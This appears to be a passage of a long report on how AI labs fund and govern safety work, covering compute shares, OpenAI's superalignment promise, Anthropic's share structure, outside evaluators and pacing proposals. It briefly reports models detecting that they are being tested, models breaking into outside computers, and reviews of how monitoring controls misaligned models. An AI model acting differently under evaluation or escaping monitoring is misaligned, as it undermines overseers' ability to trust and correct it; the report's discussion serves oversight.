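The lending continued anyway. In November Oracle said it had all the money it needed for its current construction for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Some of that money came from Oracle's own suppliers, so the risk that OpenAI can't pay now extends to companies that have no contract with it.

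## How much goes to safety, and does it rise with the money?

Compute contracts don't show how much a lab spends on safety, because the lab can use the same rented chips to train its next model and to test that model for dangerous behaviour. Outsiders therefore depend on what labs choose to count and publish. A lab can count staff, compute or money, and these measures often give different results.

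### Why the measures disagree

Some safety work needs people more than chips. Researchers who study what happens inside a model may spend weeks thinking about one small experiment, while classifiers that check every conversation for misuse need few people but many chips. A lab could therefore have 15% of its technical staff on safety and use 5% of its compute for it, and both figures would fairly describe its effort.

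The result also depends on what one divides by. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. Their invented example is a lab that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for other research, such as safety. Most of the rest is idle. That one lab could truthfully report any of these safety shares:

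| What counts as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | Research compute | 6% |
| The same research plus classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| The same research plus classifiers | All compute that isn't idle | 9% |

Labs also decide for themselves what counts as safety work, and some of it, like training on human feedback, also helps sales. Security that stops a hostile government from stealing a model also stops a competitor. If a lab reclassified such projects as safety work, its reported safety spending would rise even if the work stayed the same.

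Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would still work despite this kind of relabelling. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any rule to identify exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss some capabilities research, and they ignore activities that use little compute. That is sensible for limiting capabilities, but using the same definition to measure safety work would undercount it, since much safety research is ambiguous or uses little compute.

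Auditing also has limits. In the longer version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic logging would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown depended on it, and that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, an auditor could still tell whether a lab had cut capabilities research from 66% to 20%, as in their example, but could miss most of the safety work.

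### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

The two shares may overlap, because the safety share is based on what the compute is used for and the other on who does the work. An AI agent running a safety experiment could count toward both, so the shares don't show that Anthropic spends twice as much on automating research as on safety.

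The figure covers one week, two months before Amodei called for slower development and four months before Anthropic moved more staff to safety. A single large training run could lower the share for a week, and a round of tests before a release could raise it. The figure also excludes salaries and the compute used to serve customers.

Anthropic published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. The company expects the numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

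Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. If half of that went to research, 6% of the research compute would be worth roughly $295 million for the quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. The yearly figure would be $0.6 billion if research took a quarter of the compute, and $1.8 billion if it took three quarters. Even the lowest estimate is large for a field that relied mostly on donations a few years ago.

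Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicizing AI's risks. Readers may disagree about whether 6% of research compute is substantial, but "efforts" presumably includes staff time, and safety's share of the staff may well be larger.

### More money, smaller share

One week's figure can't show whether safety spending rises with a lab's income. Safety spending and its share of research spending can also easily move in opposite directions. If research spending grows by a factor of G and safety spending by a factor of S, safety's share changes by a factor of S/G.

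Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and OpenAI roughly quadrupled its own each year through 2025. Suppose a lab's research compute grows that fast while its safety compute doubles every year:

| | Research compute | Safety compute | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| After one year | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| After two years | 1,600 | 24 | 1.5% |

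The lab could truthfully announce that it had quadrupled safety compute in two years, even though safety's share of total compute would have fallen by three quarters. Compute for everything else would have grown almost seventeenfold.

Whether the amount or the share that goes to safety matters more depends on how safety problems grow. If safety research is mostly a fixed list of problems, the amount matters, and a rich lab will get through the list sooner. If every gain in capability brings new problems, safety work has to keep pace with capabilities, and the share (or something like it) is the better guide. The accidents of 2026 support the second view, since earlier models were not capable enough to break into outside computers on their own.

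Neither number measures how productive the work is. Anthropic's agents made a lot of progress on one well-defined safety problem for only about $18,000. If more safety research becomes that cheap, a small share of compute could produce a lot of progress. But the same agents also speed up capabilities research, so cheaper research helps only if safety gains more from it than capabilities do.

### What other labs disclose

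No other frontier lab appears to have published a comparable figure, so there is no way to tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry. Labs have also become less open in general. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, the amount of training data or training time for several of their largest systems.

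OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to publish trends in their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI published its trend first. A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The idea is that a lab would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These trends show how fast capabilities are improving, but not how much either lab spends on safety.

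Independent scorecards partly fill the gap by grading what labs do. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark leads. In its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten human survival.

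The grades are a year old, and labs score higher for publishing things, so the grades are only a loose guide to the work inside. They are still of some use here because they cover companies of very different wealth. Meta scored lower than Anthropic, even though Meta was making tens of billions of dollars a year in profit at the time and Anthropic was losing money. This suggests that safety does not come automatically with money.

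### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once promised to spend much more on safety than any lab has reported spending. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over those four years.

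The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 was a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total compute quadrupled every year, that amount would be 5% of the total by mid-2024 and 1.25% by mid-2025. The amount may have been somewhat larger than a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in hand, because "secured" could include chips ordered but not yet received. The wording also left open whether the team would get the compute at once or in instalments.

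Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the promised compute and that company leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike and Sutskever had just resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

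OpenAI had enough money but lacked spare chips, because ChatGPT had brought in far more users than anyone had planned for. A share sale in early 2024 valued the company at more than $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation ten months earlier.

This is the best evidence that a boom can work against safety even as it brings a lab more money. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a lab $3. When demand is weak and the chip would otherwise sit idle, using it for safety research costs nothing extra. When customers would pay $6 for that hour, the same research costs the lab $6 in lost sales. A boom raises both the safety budget and the cost of each hour of safety compute, and a safety team without a guaranteed share of the chips will lose them to whoever can show a higher return.

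An enforceable promise of compute for safety would need to specify a share of current compute rather than of a past total, define what counts as safety, and let someone outside the company check. OpenAI's promise did none of these. Anthropic estimates its current share at 6%, and outside checks are planned, but the company hasn't committed to maintaining that share and could use 3% next year without breaking a promise.

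### Moving people instead of money

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas. They come from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that build new models and make them run efficiently. Dozens of their colleagues had already moved indefinitely in the preceding months.

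Moving staff from capabilities to safety shifts the balance more than hiring the same number of safety researchers, because it also shrinks the capabilities team. Suppose a lab has 1,000 people on capabilities and 200 on safety, a ratio of five to one. Hiring 100 more safety researchers brings the ratio to 3.3 to one. Moving 100 people instead immediately leaves 900 people on capabilities and brings the ratio to three to one.

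Experienced engineers are also scarcer than money. After its share sale, Anthropic could have paid for almost any number of new safety staff but could not have hired 100 people who already knew how it trains its models. That knowledge is very useful for work such as securing the model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

The transfer is still hard to evaluate without knowing how many people work on safety and how many on capabilities. An excellent pretraining engineer may need months to become useful in alignment research. Anthropic can also hire replacements for the people who moved, or let AI agents do more of their old work. If the capabilities teams are back to full strength by next summer, the transfer will have increased safety work without slowing the company much.

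The announcement is also weak evidence that investors' money pays for safety. It came soon after the largest share sale on record, but Anthropic attributed it to the need for better security and alignment, and the transfer mostly slows the company's progress while using little cash. The investors' money made Anthropic able to accept that slower progress and the delay to its next training run.

### Is it enough?

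We can't answer this question from spending figures, because nobody knows how much it would cost to make an AI system safe. We can instead ask how strong a case a lab can make that its models are safe, and what that case depends on.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such a case in some detail. It argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe because they probably have no strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment would probably have shown up in testing, and monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm if it hadn't. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

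In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they were less persuaded by alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

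This is a poor return on what may be more than a billion dollars a year. If the models are safe because they lack ability, the safety work has not yet been tested, and safety will depend more on that work with each new model. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago. If so, a safety team with the same monthly output now does half as much work for each step in capability.

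METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, without the access to staff and data that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much better access when it examined automated research that autumn. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic gave it internal data over about eleven weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's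 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

More money would solve only some of these problems. It could pay for better monitoring, but Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, which sounds more like a failure of attention than of funding. For some dangers, there may be no reliable method yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe, and calls even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, raising the safety share from 6% to 12% would help less than delaying the models that need the protection.

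### Safety money from outside the labs

Many of the people who check the labs' work are funded by donations. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though Chan and Huamani note that the companies give it free access to their models. Its funding therefore doesn't depend on the labs' budgets, but it does depend on its donors' wealth, and large donors to AI safety have mostly made their money in technology booms.

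Such money can disappear quickly, as it did at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, which would have made it one of the field's largest donors. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

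In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not repay them because it had used billions of dollars of their money for other purposes. The fund's staff resigned the day before the company filed for bankruptcy, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had relied on those promises to leave jobs or hire people had to find other money within weeks.

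Some organizations that had already been paid also lost money, because the bankruptcy estate could try to recover gifts for FTX's creditors. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, decided to return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, a frontier lab, in the spring of 2022, and its estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic kept the $500 million and went on growing, while groups with unpaid grants got nothing. A backer's collapse ends donations at once, but it doesn't usually force a company to return money already invested.

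Anthropic may be the next large source of safety money. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all the company's co-founders had committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic would match. Anthropic set aside $2 billion for the match in the third quarter, which may be more than it spends on safety compute in a year.

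But these are promises to give to charity, not to AI safety. According to Fortune, Amodei argued that rich people should give to help society cope with AI's economic effects, including lost jobs. The founders' pledges are also voluntary, and the founders could revoke them. Employees can't take back shares they have already transferred to a charity.

### What a fall in the share price would do

A fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce donations first. At a valuation of $2 trillion, slightly less than in early December, a founder who pledges 80% of their stake is pledging $16 billion for every 1% of the company they own. If the founder put all of that into a foundation that kept the shares and gave away 5% of their value each year, it would donate $800 million a year at that valuation.

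| Fall in the share price | Value of the pledge | Yearly grants |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.0 billion | $800 million |
| 30% | $11.2 billion | $560 million |
| 60% | $6.4 billion | $320 million |
| 90% | $1.6 billion | $80 million |

Even if this one holding lost 90% of its value, its yearly grants would be half of what the Future Fund had committed by September 2022. The greater danger is to organizations that expand to match the funding in the table's first row and then receive only the amount in the last. Founders who felt much poorer might also reconsider their pledges.

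Anthropic's own safety budget would be less exposed for a while, because a lower share price takes no cash out of the company. Including the proceeds of its share sale, it has roughly $249 billion, less what it has spent since September. The fall would affect pay first. If a researcher earns $300,000 in cash and $700,000 in shares each year, a 60% drop in the share price cuts the total from $1 million to $580,000. Anthropic would then have to give out more shares, pay more cash or risk losing both safety and capabilities staff.

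A slump in AI shares would affect OpenAI sooner, because its plan still depends on raising $278 billion from outside. To raise $50 billion, it would have to sell 4% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but 10% at a valuation of $500 billion. Investors who can demand that much may also ask what each team contributes to sales.

If a lab could still pay its safety researchers, a slump could even make it easier for them to get compute, because losing customers would leave some of the lab's chips idle.

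The founders' pledges are a poor safeguard because a crash in AI shares would shrink donations from Anthropic's founders just as labs looked for savings. Outside groups would then have less money to hire the safety researchers whom labs let go. When FTX failed, by contrast, the release of ChatGPT set off the AI boom less than three weeks later, so the labs were soon growing while FTX's grantees looked for other money. Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares early, but they also give up votes in the company. In the example, a founder who sold half the pledged shares before a 60% fall would have $11.2 billion to give away instead of $6.4 billion.

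## Who can overrule the investors: charters, founders' votes, evaluators and governments

Anthropic's co-founders can give away nearly all their shares and still control the company, because most of their voting power comes from a special share they own together. As long as they agree, outside investors can't outvote them. But investors can also put pressure on a lab without voting, and in November 2023 such pressure helped reverse the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

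### What shareholders can force

Shareholders of an American company elect its directors and vote on mergers and changes to the charter. The directors hire the chief executive and oversee the business. Shareholders can't order a lab to release a model or cut a safety test, but in most companies they can replace directors who refuse.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against both the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which its prospectus describes as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, such a decision stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally. This gives them some discretion, and they could defend in court either delaying a model for a year or releasing it immediately.

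Only shareholders can sue over this balance, so people whom a model might harm can't sue unless they own shares. Shareholders normally need 2% of the shares, which in May would have meant a stake of about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or roughly 17,000 Anthropic shares at the early December price. A shareholder could sue for more caution as well as for more profit.

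### Anthropic's five classes of shares

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
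| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Their extra votes are meant to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. But the founders still have a personal interest in the share price. In early December each founder's shares were worth about $29 billion, and a founder who gives away the promised 80% will still have nearly $6 billion.

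Investors have largely come to accept such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, since the founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms.

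The trust is the main check on the founders. In 2023 it could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and its share of the board was due to grow with time or as the company reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Raising money from investors could therefore make them lose their board majority sooner. The trustees choose their own successors and own no shares, though Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, writes that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

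Four of the five trustees' seats are filled. The trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so their influence depends mostly on the directors they pick.

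The table shows who would probably win in various disagreements.

| Disagreement | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| The founders against all other shareholders, in a general vote | The founders, since the Class F share alone carries 50.1% and their Class A shares add more |
| The founders against each other, with no majority | Class A holders, because the Class F votes then split in the same proportions as theirs |
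| The founders against the trust, over who should be chief executive | The trust's directors, if they vote together and all their seats are filled |
| The founders and employees against the trust | The founders and employees, by Mowshowitz's reading |
| A merger or a change to the charter | Normally nobody alone, since it needs both the board and a shareholder vote |

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust wasn't using its right to a majority.

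Outsiders also could not read the trust's founding agreement at that point. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Employees' shares now act as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need employees' support to defeat the trust.

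The Class F share disappears if the founders' joint company has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide general votes, though the trust would still choose most of the board.

### Control of the other labs

Under the reorganization OpenAI completed in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it owned only about 26% of the shares at the time. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the foundation can halt a model's release. These terms, which OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, are stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance mission and returns. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would often have been overruling their own decisions.

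Google DeepMind has no such protection from Alphabet, which owns all of it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021.

xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, and now belongs to SpaceX. Weinberg reports that SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before going public, and that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares.

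Outside shareholders can't easily outvote the people in charge of any of these labs, but that doesn't make the labs careful. Musk and Zuckerberg are as well protected as Amodei, and both xAI and Meta got a D in the December 2025 AI Safety Index. Extra votes let a leader resist investors whether the leader wants to move more slowly than they do or faster.

### How investors win without votes

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and no investor had a vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Altman was back five days later, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

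Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, about three times its value early that year. Without Altman, that deal was in doubt. Some investors also explored suing the board.

Money was one reason the board lost, but many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the directors barely explained their decision. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so the crisis is poor evidence about how investors would treat a safety decision. It is much better evidence that formal control gives a board little power if the staff can leave and take most of the company's value with them.

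Investors can still use the same channels, but their influence varies by lab. The next financing matters most to OpenAI, whose plan needs $278 billion in outside funding. Anthropic has far more cash, but some of the money promised to it has a deadline. According to an Amazon filing quoted by AllMind, $15 billion is in a facility that expires 30 months after "a liquidity event". If the November share sale counts as one, Anthropic has until about May 2029 to reach the compute milestones that release the money.

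Staff paid in shares put pressure on managers when the share price falls, because the lab has to make up their lost pay or risk them leaving. At Anthropic, these employees also hold the Class E votes that the founders would need to act against the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to be heard in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on some matters. The share price affects how much money they lose if they vote for caution.

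Lenders can write conditions into a loan. Suppose a lab must keep at least $20 billion in cash and has $22 billion. If delaying a model costs the lab $3 billion, its cash falls below the minimum, and the lenders may be able to demand early repayment or a higher interest rate even though the lab can still pay its bills. Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, however few votes they have. The risk of a lawsuit gives a lab a reason to be open about why a model is late, but doesn't oblige the lab to release the model.

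### Outsiders inside the labs

Embedded evaluators have roughly the same access to a lab as an employee, so they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Testing a model just before release is too late to catch some dangers. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final model could not have caught it. Labs may also use a model internally long before they release it. In addition, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

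Anthropic has moved fairly quickly since promising such access in September. By October 20, six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's minimum works out to $200 million a year, about half a percent of what it spends on compute. Anthropic's rules bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially. Accenture is a slightly awkward choice because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them.

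Evaluators also lack the power to stop a lab, which decides for itself whether to carry on training. Anthropic can remove confidential material from METR's reports, but METR may disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad finding. A critical report could still affect what the lab does by alarming regulators, staff or shareholders.

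### The White House Accord and Amodei's five principles

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

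Amodei wants a law that goes much further. His November essay proposes five principles, summarized by Parekh, that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. A lab assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
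3. Embedded evaluators work inside the labs, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. A lab waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A lab may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

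The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Suppose a lab takes 90 days to build a model, and each model then lets it build the next in half the time. With a waiting period of w days between one model and the next, the time to build ten models is

total = 90 + 45 + 22.5 + … + 0.18 + 9w

The building times alone add up to only about 180 days, because each is half the last.

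| Waiting period | Time to build ten models | Gap between the ninth and tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 4 hours |
| 14 days (Anthropic's present rule) | 306 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 720 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 990 days | 90 days |

Amodei proposes that the law set a limit of 60 to 90 days. This would hardly affect a lab that spends a year on each model, but it would prevent new models from arriving faster than people can test them.

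The table exaggerates the effect, since the lab could keep working with its older models during the wait. A lab might also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. Someone would have to judge whether an experiment was meant to improve capabilities or safety, which is often unclear. Embedded evaluators could make those judgments, but only if the law set the criteria.

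### Why labs need permission to slow down together

Labs that agree to slow down may break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products looks a lot like a cartel's promise to limit output. Customers could sue for three times their losses.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An American engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Courts have reason to be suspicious, since an agreement to go slowly can also hold back safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

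A lab can slow down alone, and labs can lobby together for a law that slows them all. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing.

Even with permission to make the agreement, each lab could gain by breaking it. In the earlier example of two equal labs, with second place worth half as much as first, each lab expects 0.75V if both wait ten months, where V is the value of first place. A lab that cheats can get at most about 0.81V, by releasing after two and a half months. A fine of 6% of V would remove that gain. If regulators caught only half of all cheats, the fine would have to be about 12% of V. Evaluators inside the labs would help by making cheats easier to catch.

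A binding law would also give directors an answer to any shareholders who want a faster release. Shareholders can't expect directors to break the law, and rival labs would have to wait too.

### Who should set the pace?

Amodei's critics doubt that a company's own promises can do much of this. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the labs to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only twelve weeks in total.

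Anthropic could also drop the 14 days at any time, since Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Its record gives critics some reason to worry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* relays one critic's account that employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound them in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally in February 2026.

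Karpf objects to the source of the proposals as much as to their content, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown. Parekh reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Amodei's September plan within hours. That could mean they share his fears or expect the rules to suit them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, opposed the plan.

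Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, want governments rather than companies to set the limits on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments jointly limit AI training and dangerous research, and track AI chips to check that everyone complies. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

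His proposed law partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because the government or licensed testers, not Anthropic, would have the power to block a model. But they might not use that power. The US government has its own reasons to want American labs to move quickly, and the accord it signed with them in September left the companies to police themselves.

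## Railways, nuclear power and telecoms: overbuilding, consolidation and safety

British railway companies largely policed themselves for half a century, and government inspectors could rarely compel them to act. American nuclear operators did better after 1979, when they set up a body to inspect one another, backed by a strong regulator. Both industries went through investment booms that ended badly, as American telecoms did around 2000.

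### The railway mania of the 1840s

In the early 1840s British railways were paying good dividends, and investors expected new lines to do as well. Companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament authorized 91 miles of railway in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investment peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national budget was about £50 million.

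Odlyzko estimates that total spending over the mania was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in an economy the size of America's. The $1.57 trillion of AI compute contracts that AIStockWire counted is about a third of that, though technology companies also build data centres for their own use.

Investors were right that railway traffic would grow. Total revenue in the table is miles multiplied by revenue per mile, with figures from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

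| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

Between 1845 and 1849, total railway revenue rose by 43% but mileage rose by 136%, so revenue per mile fell by 39%. An index of railway shares fell by 64% over roughly the same period.

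Promoters had also underestimated costs. The East Anglian Railway, which three small companies formed in 1847, is an extreme case. Its promoters expected to spend £764,400 and make a yearly profit of £58,506, a return of 7.7%. Each mile cost £18,342 instead of the expected £8,786, and even in 1855 yearly revenue per mile was only £687 instead of the expected £1,070. If running costs took the share of revenue that the promoters had planned for, the return was about 2.4%.

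Railway construction continued long after share prices began to fall. Parliament authorized only 8 miles of new line in 1850, yet companies invested more that year than in any year before 1845. They had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for none. The same reasoning would apply to a half-built data centre, so spending on AI might fall much more slowly than AI share prices.

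Historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. Odlyzko argues that they ignored trustworthy evidence that demand would be too low. *Railway Mania* (2011) summarizes the economist Gareth Campbell's opposing view that share prices were reasonable given the dividends railways paid. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found very few naive investors in the records. Railway insiders put in a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

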